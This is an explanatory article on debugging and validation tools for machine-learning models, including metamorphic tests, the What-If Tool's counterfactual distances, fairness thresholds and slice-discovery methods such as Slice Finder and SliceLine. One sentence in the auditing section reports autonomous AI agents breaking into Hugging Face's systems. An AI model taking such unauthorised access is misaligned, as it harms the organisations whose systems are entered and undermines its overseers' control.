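# Debugging and visualisation tools for machine-learning models and their limits for custom validation

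## What is a trained model checked for, and what is a validation rule?

Debugging and visualisation tools for machine learning help people find out where a trained model goes wrong, and why. A trained model is a program whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. To build a spam filter, for instance, a developer gives a learning algorithm thousands of old emails, each labelled as spam or not, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. A model trained this way can work well and still fail in ways that the developer never chose and cannot find by reading the code. Some tools chart the model's errors or display its internal values, and others run tests that the user has written.

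A spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually based on a score. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does. So the errors users see depend partly on a threshold the developer chose after training.

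Counting errors takes labels, the answers recorded as correct for each input. With two classes, every comparison of output and label lands in one of four cells, and the table of the four counts is the confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which output and label agree. It is the best-known metric, a metric being any number that summarises a model's performance on a set of inputs. Here are the counts for an invented filter and 1,000 test emails, 50 of them in Portuguese:

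| | All emails | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam sent to the spam folder (true positives) | 160 | 156 | 4 |
| Spam left in the inbox (false negatives) | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| Legitimate mail sent to the spam folder (false positives) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Legitimate mail left in the inbox (true negatives) | 780 | 764 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 97% | 40% |

The filter is less accurate than a coin toss on Portuguese emails. This barely affects its overall accuracy because the slice (a subset of inputs that share a property, here language) is so small. If the filter had misfiled all 50 Portuguese emails, its overall accuracy would still have been 92%. Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. If one email in 10,000 is spam, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

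Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found the same pattern in a medical model. They trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and measured an accuracy of 0.87 on 22,281 test images. When they sorted those images by recorded facts such as sex, age or the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The gaps were wider when an algorithm grouped similar images. Across its 15 groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flagged, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Accuracy varies partly because the condition is more common in some groups than in others, but sensitivity does not depend on how common it is. The group with a sensitivity of 0.10, which leaned towards men with a high body-mass index, had an accuracy of 0.89, better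 than the model's average. The margin of error on that sensitivity is as large as the figure itself, but even at the top of the margin the model missed most of the group's sick patients, and a check on accuracy alone would not have caught this.

### Debugging, auditing and monitoring

*A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists several properties that people check in a model besides correctness, namely efficiency, fairness, reliability and security. It also separates testing, which reveals that something is wrong, from debugging, which locates the cause and fixes it. The spam filter's 40% is a test result. Debugging starts when the developer asks whether the training emails contained any Portuguese, or whether an earlier processing step mangled the accented letters.

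An auditor checks a model against an outside standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a software-engineering definition of an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to standards such as regulations and specifications. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), the auditor may work inside the organisation that built the system, but an audit continues after the analysis because the organisation has to answer for the findings.

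Outside auditors usually see little. Raji and colleagues write that they can reach only the model's outputs, since companies often protect training data as a trade secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Access can remain limited even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

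Monitoring means measuring a model once it is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that it is needed because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also change after people have come to rely on it. In interviews with 18 machine-learning practitioners for *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) heard that one speech-training company had to replace Google's transcription service with Amazon's after an update to Google's model stopped it detecting filler words such as "um", which the company's product needed.

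Hall and Burt (2019) point out in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* that computing a model's errors requires the true outcomes, which makes error analysis hard in real time. These labels are scarcer than in a laboratory test because a bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Black-box and white-box access

The checks a person can run on a model depend on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels of access. Black-box access only lets a person send inputs to the model and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights (the numbers that training adjusted), the activations (the values that the model's artificial neurons take for a given input) and the gradients (how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed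 slightly). They can also train the model further. Grey-box access covers the partial views in between. Access to source code, documentation and training data is classed separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so unusual failures go unnoticed, and an outsider cannot study the model separately from any filters in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. It also notes that a check that never looks inside the model works the same way on any kind of model, which matters a good deal for tools.

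How much it helps to see inside a model depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, deeper access was decisive. Both results come from small classifiers built for the experiment, so they are better evidence that the value of access varies with the task than of how much access a real audit would need.

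### Four forms of validation rule

The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a bug as an imperfection that causes a discordance between "the existing and the required conditions", so someone has to state what a model is required to do before anyone can call its behaviour a bug. A validation rule states such a requirement in a form that can be checked repeatedly. It amounts to a function r(x, y, c), where x is the input, y is the model's output and c is any other context the check needs, such as the label, the outputs for other inputs or a second sensor's reading. The function returns pass or fail, or a number for the severity of the violation.

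A common validation rule is a threshold on a slice metric. Cabrera and colleagues, who present the evaluation tool Zeno, call this a behavioural unit test. Their toy example requires a cat-and-dog classifier to exceed 70% accuracy on dogs with pointy ears. Measuring accuracy requires a label for every input in the slice, but some other slice metrics do not. For example, Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment measures the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group but not the right answers. Threshold rules give erratic results on small slices. If a model's true accuracy on some kind of input is 72% and the slice holds 50 examples, the measured accuracy will fall below 70% by chance about three times in ten.

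A metamorphic test compares two runs of the model. The tester changes an input in a known way and states how the output should respond. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, uses the example that a number and its negative have the same square, so one can test a squaring program without knowing any squares. For a model that rates the sentiment of a text, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that swapping a word for a synonym should not change the rating. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped place names in tweets about airlines, and Google's commercial sentiment model of the time failed 20.8% of those tests.

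Metamorphic tests need no labels, so a single rule can check a model on millions of generated inputs. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass. Changing the input can also alter more than the tester intended, as when a paraphrase shifts the meaning. Terragni's group manually reviewed 937 violations by language models and judged only about 62% of them to be real faults.

Consistency rules are suitable for monitoring because they compare outputs the system already produces and don't require the tester to alter an input. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) describe a self-driving car with one model that detects objects in camera images and another that detects them in laser scanner data. Their rule uses no labels. It counts the objects detected by the laser model that don't overlap with any detected by the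 camera model, and returns the count as a severity score. A count above zero means that at least one of the models is wrong, but doesn't identify which. Rules can also compare outputs over time. If a car disappears for one video frame and returns in the next, this suggests a detection error. Kang and colleagues call such functions model assertions.

The fourth form, a domain constraint, comes from knowledge of the field where the model is used. A lender may require that a loan score not fall when only income rises. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call this property weak monotonicity. For any two applicants x and x′ who are identical except that x′ has the higher income, the model M must satisfy M(x) ≤ M(x′). Checking this rule requires no labels, because it only compares two of the model's scores. One counterexample is enough to show that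 the model violates it. Other domain constraints apply to one output at a time. Hall and Burt, for example, mention checking a customer's age when a model recommends showing them alcohol advertisements.

A model can break a constraint that its training data satisfies. Sharma and Wehrheim give five loan records in which a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan, and a decision tree (a model made of nested if-then questions) that classifies all five correctly. Yet the tree gives a "high" loan to an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9, and only a "medium" one to the same applicant with a contract length of 10. The tree does satisfy the rule that a higher income must never bring a smaller loan when everything else is the same. It fails the strong version of that rule, which Sharma and Wehrheim also define and which applies whatever else differs between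 the applicants. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which version they mean.

Testing pairs of applicants requires only black-box access to the model. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) considers differentiable models, for which one can instead check that the slope of the score with respect to income is never negative. This check requires gradients, which not every type of model has.

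### Rules that users demand and rules that tools extract

In all four forms, a person sets a requirement for the model. Writers on visual tools often use "rule" to mean something else, an if-then statement that a tool extracts from a model to describe what the model already does. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) generates artificial inputs that resemble the training data, has the model classify them, and then trains a list of if-then rules on the model's answers instead of the true labels. It measures the list's quality by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the list and the model agree. A list with perfect fidelity therefore reproduces the model's mistakes on those inputs. *RuleExplorer* (2024) presents a similar display for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. It shows how many samples each rule covers and how accurate the rule is on them, but the user has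 to notice any rule that looks wrong.

From the loan tree, a tool could extract the rule "if the contract length is at least 10 and the income is below $50,000, the loan is medium". This rule describes the tree correctly, but the behaviour it describes is part of why the tree violates the lender's demand about contracts. *RBT4DNN* (2025) presents a method for testing neural networks against requirements, which developers write as if-then-shall statements. The "shall" marks a demand, so a model that departs from the statement is at fault, whereas an extracted rule that doesn't match the model is just a poor description of it.

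Rules extracted from a model can still help to check the rules it must satisfy. Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate a black-box model, search the tree for pairs of inputs that break the monotonicity rule, and then test those pairs on the original model.

A validation rule is a function of a model's inputs and outputs, so it can run against a decision tree or a neural network. But practitioners have had trouble finding tools that work across types of model. Of the 18 people whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed, ten kept test sets for particular behaviours. None of these ten used a standard framework, mainly because the existing tools did not work for their data or their types of model, so they wrote their own scripts and web interfaces. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did. Hall and Burt recommended the What-If Tool, a visual debugger, only for "certain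 kinds of models" built with Google's TensorFlow library. Eighteen people found through social media and personal contacts are not a representative sample of the profession, and tools have changed since 2023. Still, their complaints suggest that debugging tools work only with particular types of model and give users little help in stating and checking their own rules. Both claims can be examined tool by tool.

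## What can a visual debugger for a classifier show?

A confusion matrix shows how many errors a classifier makes, but not which inputs it gets wrong. Visual debuggers, which are interactive graphical tools for examining a trained model, display those inputs so that a developer can inspect individual mistakes. The ones in this section are all black-box tools.

### Early designs

ModelTracker, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2015, positions each input by the model's score, so a spam email with a score of 0.03 stands out among the legitimate mail. Squares handles classifiers with more than two classes by drawing histograms of the scores side by side. Prospector (2016) lets the user change one value in an input, such as a loan applicant's age, and see how the score responds.

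Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold*, object that Squares displays each model's results separately, so a user can't tell whether two models fail on the same inputs. Their tool, Manifold, developed at Uber, draws a scatterplot for each pair of models and each class. Each dot is one input. A dot lies on the right if the first model assigned the input to the class and on the left if it chose another class, and the horizontal distance from the centre is that model's score. The vertical axis works the same way for the second model. The models therefore agree on the inputs in the upper right and lower left corners and disagree on those in the other two. A dot's colour shows whether the input's label is the plotted class.

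In one example, a data scientist had trained 12 models to recognise which of three horror writers wrote a passage. She selected passages that her best model, a neural network, had wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft with high scores, while a simpler model had not. Manifold compared the words in this selection with those in each author's work. The most frequent word in the selection was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft, so she considered removing it or reducing its weight. It was only a guess that this word caused the errors, and she would have had to retrain the model to test it.

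Manifold plots models in pairs, so comparing twelve models, which form 66 pairs, takes many scatterplots. Zhang and colleagues tried showing three models at once, but a triangular plot put an input with three high scores on the same spot as one with three low scores, and three-dimensional plots were too complicated. Ten practitioners at the company gave feedback on Manifold and agreed that plotting models in pairs helped them find suspicious inputs more efficiently. Two found the negative half of the axes confusing until they got used to it.

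### The What-If Tool on census data

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, the dashboard for its TensorFlow machine-learning library. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it on 500 US census records and two models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One model is a neural network and the other is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature (a recorded property such as age or weekly working hours) by a fixed weight and adds the results.

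The tool opens with a scatterplot of the two models' scores, where dots far from the diagonal are people on whom the models disagree. Wexler and colleagues pick one of them, a person with a capital gain of $3,411. The linear classifier predicts a high income, but the network's score is 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5. They change the capital gain to $20,000 in the datapoint editor and run the models again, and the network's score rises to 0.991.

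This suggests that the network gives higher scores to people with larger capital gains. But the tool can also look up the nearest counterfactual example, which is the most similar record in the data that gets a different output from the model. Here, that record describes a slightly younger person who works longer hours and has no capital gain, and the network predicts a high income for this person too.

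A partial dependence plot explains the puzzle. The tool varies one feature of a chosen record, keeps the others fixed, and plots the model's score at each value. For capital gain, the linear classifier's curve only rises. The network's curve is higher at zero than at small gains, then climbs again for large ones. The chosen person's capital gain falls in the dip, so changing it in either direction raises the score. Wexler and colleagues found a likely reason for the curve's shape in the tool's charts of feature distributions. In the data, 90% of the capital gains are zero, and the rest range up to about $100,000.

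A user could easily miss this dip, because by default the tool tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Here these values would be about $11,000 apart, so the user would have to set a narrower range to see what happens around $3,411.

The tool can also average the curves of all the loaded records. The average can be flat even when the feature matters, if the score rises for some people and falls for others. Changing only one feature can produce unrealistic records, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's score for such a record is weak evidence of how it scores real people.

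### How the tool finds the nearest counterfactual

To find the most similar record, the tool needs a measure of distance. Wexler and colleagues give one that works without any input from the user. For a numeric feature, it takes the difference between the two records and divides it by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For a categorical feature, such as sex or occupation, two records with the same value have a distance of zero. If the values differ, the distance is the probability that two records drawn from the data would share a value. By default, the tool adds up these distances across all features:

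d(a, b) = Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ| / sⱼ (over the numeric features) + Σ pₖ (over the categorical features on which a and b differ)

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. The probability pₖ is the sum of the squared shares of feature k's values. For example, if 68% of the people are men and 32% are women, pₖ is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.56. The table shows how much several differences add to the distance, assuming standard deviations of 14 years for age and $7,400 for capital gain.

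| Difference between two records | Calculation | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years of age | 7 / 14 | 0.50 |
| A capital gain of $3,411 against none | 3,411 / 7,400 | 0.46 |
| Sex (68% men, 32% women) | 0.68² + 0.32² | 0.56 |
| A category with 500 equally common values | 500 × (1/500)² | 0.002 |

In the last row, a mismatch in a feature with 500 equally common values adds only as much to the total as a ten-day difference in age. This is partly reasonable, since almost any two records will differ in such a feature. But the tool picks the record with the smallest total, so it favours counterfactuals that differ in features with many values. For example, it would choose a record that differs only in the 500-value feature over one that differs only by a year of age, which adds 0.07.

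Users can switch to the L² norm, which squares the distances before adding them and takes the square root of the sum. A small distance then adds even less to the total when the records also differ in other ways.

### Officer identity in the Boston police data

The distance measure matters for one of the tool's best-known case studies. Three students at MIT trained a linear classifier on a random sample from a dataset of about 150,000 street stops by the Boston police from 2011 to 2015. The classifier predicted whether an officer had frisked or searched the person. With the What-If Tool, the students saw that the nearest counterfactual for many records was identical except for the date and the officer's ID number. Wexler and colleagues report that the students concluded the officer was the most salient feature, although age, gender and race were also important.

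A mismatch in officer ID adds almost nothing to the distance between two records. *Machine Learning Analysis on the Fairness of the Boston Police Department* (Kumar, Tang and Zhong, 2018) lists the make-up of a test set of 50,000 stops, from which one can calculate how much other mismatches add. A mismatch in sex adds 0.79, one in race 0.41, and one in age group 0.31. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, a mismatch in officer would add 0.002, about 1/200 of what race adds. The date, stored as text with a separate value for each day, would add even less. So the tool would select a record with a different officer and date even if a record of a person of another race would also have flipped the prediction.

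If the two records in a pair differ only in officer and date, and the model classifies them differently, one or both of those features must have caused the difference. But the pairs can't show that the officer matters more than race, because the search heavily favoured pairs that differ in officer.

The students also had evidence that didn't depend on the distance. They trained nine more models, each with one feature blanked out, and compared them with the original. Without officer ID, true positives fell from 17.5% of all records to 12.9%, which means the original model detected half of the frisks and searches and the new one detected 37%. Without the date, true positives fell only to 17.1%, and blanking out any other feature changed them by at most half a percentage point. This is good evidence that officer ID helped the model in a way the other features could not replace. It is weaker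 evidence that race did not matter, since the model without race still had the person's complexion and the police district.

The ranking changes under a different test, in which the students gave every record in the test set the same value for a feature and counted how many people the model then flagged. This is close to an averaged partial dependence plot, but with predicted classes instead of scores. The model flagged 27.4% of people on the unaltered records, 5.8% with everyone set to female, and 29.4% with everyone set to male. It flagged 33.5% when everyone was a teenager and 11% when everyone was over 60. For race, excluding two groups with very few records, the share ranged from 24.2% with everyone white to 29.8% with everyone Asian. Kumar and colleagues report no such test for officers, so their results support the claim that the officer matters, but not that the officer matters most.

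Conclusions about the model may not apply to the police. The original model was right about 71.5% of the time, compared with about 65% for always predicting "no frisk". An officer's ID may also stand in for things missing from the data, such as a shift or a posting to a unit that handles more dangerous calls. Kumar and colleagues note that their model might not be a good model of police behaviour.

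One of their comparisons has a coding error. To check whether the people frisked resembled the people stopped, they wrote a separate script that counts a frisk or search only if the record's action code begins with F or S. Most of these codes, such as "IOF" for interrogate, observe and frisk, begin with another letter. The script therefore found only 1,173 frisks and searches among 50,000 stops, while about 35% of the records in the confusion matrices are labelled as frisks or searches. This undermines their finding that the police treated most racial groups in proportion. The script ran outside the What-If Tool, so the tool could not expose the error.

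### Changing the distance

Since version 1.4, users have been able to supply their own distance function. Wexler (2019) announced the option in *What-If Tool 1.4 released*, about ten months after the students finished their report. According to the What-If Tool's *Getting Started in Notebooks*, the user writes a Python function that takes one record and a list of others and returns the distance to each. A function that added 1 for every categorical mismatch would have counted a difference in officer the same as a difference in race. The tool's *Find a Counterfactual* mentions custom distances only for notebooks, the interactive documents in which many data scientists write code.

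A custom distance function is almost essential for images and free text. The default distance leaves out any feature whose value is unique to each record, so it would leave out the pictures. The documentation suggests comparing image embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise each picture.

Even with a custom distance, the tool only searches the records the user has loaded. The counterfactual is therefore always a real record, but it may not be very close to the original if the dataset is small. Other tools create new inputs. DiCE, for example, can sample points near the original and lets the user specify which features may vary, as InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* explains. A user could then hold the officer fixed and ask what else would change the prediction.

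### Thresholds, costs and fairness

The What-If Tool can also show the consequences of moving the classification threshold. The user states how costly the two kinds of error are relative to each other, and the tool finds the threshold that works best on the loaded data. If r is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, the best threshold is the one that minimises

r × (number of false positives) + (number of false negatives)

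The default cost ratio is 1, which gives the threshold with the highest accuracy. Wexler and colleagues mention cancer screening as a case where false alarms may be preferable to missed cases. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, so the cost ratio r is 1/9. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is r / (1 + r), or 0.1. At that score there are nine healthy people for every sick one, so flagging them all is as bad as flagging none.

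The user can set a separate threshold for each slice, or have the tool choose the thresholds by one of five strategies:

| Strategy | How the tool sets the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One threshold for everyone, from the cost ratio alone |
| Group thresholds | The best threshold for each slice, from the cost ratio alone |
| Demographic parity | The model predicts the positive class for a similar share of each slice |
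| Equal opportunity | Among the positive predictions, a similar share is correct in each slice |
| Equal accuracy | A similar share of all predictions is correct in each slice |

The definition of equal opportunity used here follows Wexler and colleagues and differs from the usual one. They cite a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and two co-authors, in which equal opportunity requires the model to detect the same share of actual positives in each group. A model can satisfy one definition and fail the other, so anyone who relies on the strategy should check the resulting confusion matrices.

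In the census example, both models are more accurate for women than for men at a threshold of 0.5, and both predict a high income for a much larger share of men. The labels contain a similar gap, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail demographic parity on this data. To reach demographic parity, the tool raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women. The tool calculates the effect of each strategy, but the user has to decide which one is appropriate.

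All five strategies leave the model unchanged and alter only how its scores become decisions. They also depend on the tool's code being correct. For four days in 2019, version 1.4 sometimes assigned the right thresholds to the wrong slices, until Wexler released a fix.

### Two bugs in production models

Wexler and colleagues describe two cases in which users at a large technology company used the tool to find bugs. Both involved regression models, which predict a number instead of a class.

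In one case, a researcher loaded 2,000 test records and a model that was already in use. After editing some values by hand, the researcher looked at the partial dependence plots and noticed that the curve for one feature was flat for every record, although this feature should have had a large effect. The code that fed data to the model in production turned out to have been leaving the feature out for some time.

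In the other, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer then plotted the training data and saw that, for the first version only, the value to predict was almost always larger than the initial measurement. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last measurements. Ordinary metrics had not revealed this because the same code had prepared the training and test data, so the model was tested on the same wrong problem it had learned to solve.

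In both cases the tool displayed a pattern and a person recognised that it was wrong. The tool didn't mark the flat curve as an error, and a flat curve would have been correct for a feature that shouldn't matter. A metamorphic test could have caught the missing feature automatically, by changing its value and requiring the prediction to change, but someone would first have had to think of writing it. The tool's developers chose these two cases to report, and they don't say how many users found nothing or overlooked a bug.

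### Limits and maintenance

The What-If Tool works with more kinds of model than Hall and Burt's advice in 2019 implied. In a notebook, it accepts any classifier or regression model that the user can query from Python. Its other limits are harder to get around:

- It compares at most two models at a time.
- It slices the data by one feature or by the intersection of two. To examine older women born abroad, for example, a user would have to add a combined column to the data beforehand.
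- The fairness strategies work only for binary classifiers, which have two classes.
- It draws no partial dependence plots for images or for features with unique values.
- It has no export function for charts. The What-If Tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommend taking a screenshot or sharing the notebook.

The tool can also handle only a limited amount of data, because it keeps everything in the browser's memory. Wexler and colleagues put the limit on an ordinary laptop at about 100,000 rows of tabular data, or 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. The documentation is inconsistent. The notebook guide gives a general figure of around 10,000 records, while the FAQ mentions hundreds of thousands of table rows but only a few hundred images.

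Some early users of the What-If Tool asked to add their own metrics and fairness constraints through the interface, and others wanted it to search automatically for slices of data on which a model performed poorly. Google has since stopped developing the tool. In November 2022, a developer replied to a feature request on its forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, that there were "no plans to add new features such as this". The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13 list the What-If Tool plugin as "unsupported" and direct users to the Learning Interpretability Tool, another Google debugger.

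The index RepositoryStats dates the last release, version 1.8.1, to October 2021, and it is still the version that PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, offers. Another index, Ecosyste.ms, records a code change as late as September 2024. Google PAIR's *Tools & Platforms* page still lists the tool without mentioning that support has ended.

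## How do tools find the groups of inputs on which a model fails?

The What-If Tool can slice data by one or two features, but the user has to choose them. Some tools let an auditor define narrower groups and compare them. Others search the data for slices on which the model does badly, as some early users of the What-If Tool wanted.

### Auditing groups chosen by hand

A model can look fair when an auditor checks one feature at a time. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example in which a classifier is 67% to 72% accurate on every group defined by one feature, but accuracy is as low as 40% on groups defined by two.

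FairVis splits the data by any combination of features. A user who selects race and sex gets one group for each pairing of values. The tool computes a confusion matrix for each group and calculates up to ten metrics from it. Each metric has its own strip with a mark for every group, so a group with an unusual value stands out.

The developers demonstrate FairVis on COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives US defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. They treat any score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend. The label records whether police arrested the person again within two years. COMPAS gave scores above 4 to 43% of African-American men who were not rearrested, compared with about 29% of all defendants who were not rearrested.

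The charts also show that almost 60% of the African-American men had a new arrest, compared with just over 40% of the white men. When groups differ in this way, a model generally can't satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once, so the user has to decide which metric matters most. The labels are also limited because they record arrests, not crimes.

Fairness toolkits make similar comparisons in code. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Poland, 2022) describes two. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 fairness metrics and ten algorithms for reducing bias, but sometimes requires the user to convert the data into a special two-class format. With Aequitas, the user supplies the model's results, chooses the groups to protect and a reference group, and receives a report on the disparities. A third toolkit, Fairlearn, takes any metric function the user provides and calculates it separately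 for each group.

These toolkits need the model's outputs and a record of each person's group, and most of their metrics also need labels. A company that doesn't record its customers' race can't use them to compare error rates by race. FairVis requires the same data and works only with tabular data and two-class classifiers.

FairVis can also suggest groups. It clusters similar records and describes each cluster by the features on which its members agree most. In the COMPAS data, one suggested group had 249 members, mainly white women charged with a felony, and a false positive rate of 39%.

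This could be a chance result. About 137 of the 249 had no new arrest, so the group's false positive rate has a margin of error of around eight percentage points either way, and that range barely excludes the average of 29%. The user also found the group by sorting many clusters by their false positive rate, which brings clusters with rates that are high by chance to the top. FairVis lets users hide small groups, but this doesn't correct for the number of groups they look through.

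### Slice Finder

An automatic search faces this problem on a much larger scale. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) uses the census data on which the What-If Tool was demonstrated, prepared as a table of 14 features with 162 values in total. This table contains up to 13,000 slices with two conditions, such as "female and aged 30 to 39", and up to 700,000 with three.

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compares each slice with the rest of the data. It uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In the census example this is log loss, which is zero for a perfect score and about 0.69 for a model that always answers 0.5. The tool first calculates an effect size:

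φ = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the losses inside and outside the slice. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Chung and colleagues give these values for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000:

| Slice | Records | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
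| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| People with a doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The loss is higher for professionals than for men, but the effect size is smaller because the tool compares men with women, for whom the loss is only 0.22, and professionals with people in all other occupations.

A large effect size in a small slice may still be due to chance, so the tool also runs Welch's t-test:

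t = (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records inside and outside the slice. The same difference in loss gives a larger t, and so stronger evidence, when the slice has more records.

One such test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a slice that is no worse than the rest. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, and Slice Finder may run thousands. Slice Finder limits false alarms with α-investing. It starts with a fixed amount of error probability, uses some on every test, and regains some whenever a test finds a significant slice. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries.

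Slice Finder tests broad slices first and risks its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real problems turn up early. A failed test leaves little for the narrower slices tested later.

For the census model, the search returned these five slices:

- married people (14,065 records, effect size 0.58)
- husbands (12,463 records, 0.52)
- wives (1,406 records, 0.46)
- people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94 records, 0.87)
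- people with a capital gain of exactly $4,386 (67 records, 0.94)

The first slice covers nearly half the data, so it doesn't help a developer much. Slice Finder stops adding conditions to a slice once it qualifies, so it would never report a subgroup of married people for whom the model is much worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this rule might hide the most interesting slices.

### SliceLine

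Sagadeeva and Boehm's own tool, SliceLine, replaces the two tests with a single score:

score = a × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − a) × (n / slice size − 1)

The first part of the score rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises a small slice. Here n is the number of inputs in the data, and a is a weight that the user sets, which is 0.95 in most of the experiments. SliceLine returns the slices with the highest scores above zero.

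Take 10,000 inputs with an average error of 10%, and two slices that each have an error of 30%:

| Slice size | Reward for error | Penalty for size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 | 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 | −0.55 |
| 500 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 | 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 | 0.95 |

SliceLine would not report the slice of 200, even though the model makes 60 errors there instead of the expected 20, far too many to be chance. At this error rate, a slice needs at least 257 inputs to get a positive score. But in Slice Finder, if each error counts as a loss of 1, the slice of 200 has an effect size of 0.53, above the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, and it easily passes the t-test.

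More data would not help, because the penalty depends on the slice's share of the data. A slice of 20,000 inputs out of a million would also score −0.55. Raising the weight a to 0.99 lifts the score to 1.49, so it can help to try several weights when small groups matter. By default, SliceLine also ignores any slice with less than 1% of the data or fewer than 32 inputs, which would rule out both capital-gain slices that Slice Finder found.

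In return, SliceLine guarantees that it finds the highest-scoring slices within the user's limit on the number of conditions. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase its size or its total error, so the tool can calculate the highest score any narrower slice could reach and skip those that can't be among the top slices. It searched the census data for slices with up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds. On a dataset with 192 million rows, a cluster of computers took under 45 minutes to search for slices with up to six conditions.

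The Python library Sliceline, which implements the SliceLine method, needs only a table of features and a list of the model's errors, so it works with any model that makes predictions about rows in a table. AutoSlicer, a method from 2022, combines a significance threshold like Slice Finder's with a minimum slice size like SliceLine's.

### Images and text without useful columns

SliceLine would easily find the Portuguese emails from the spam example, which score 7.6, but only if the table has a column for language. Photographs and free text often come without such columns. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) mentions classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by looking for a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often miss patients who have no drain yet, and hospitals may not record which X-rays show one.

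Slice-discovery methods use embeddings instead of columns to find groups of inputs. Similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings, so if the model's errors cluster together, the inputs may have something in common that a person can recognise.

*The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches the embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under test for a centre point around which the model's average loss is as high as possible. Inputs count less the further they lie from the centre, and the total weight must reach a minimum, such as 2% of the dataset, to prevent the search from selecting only a handful of outliers.

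On a sentiment model trained on English, the first spotlight picked out Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative. A developer who sorted the reviews by loss would have missed this, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. In a dataset of faces, the method separately found side views, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor lighting and Asian faces, although it had no information about age or race.

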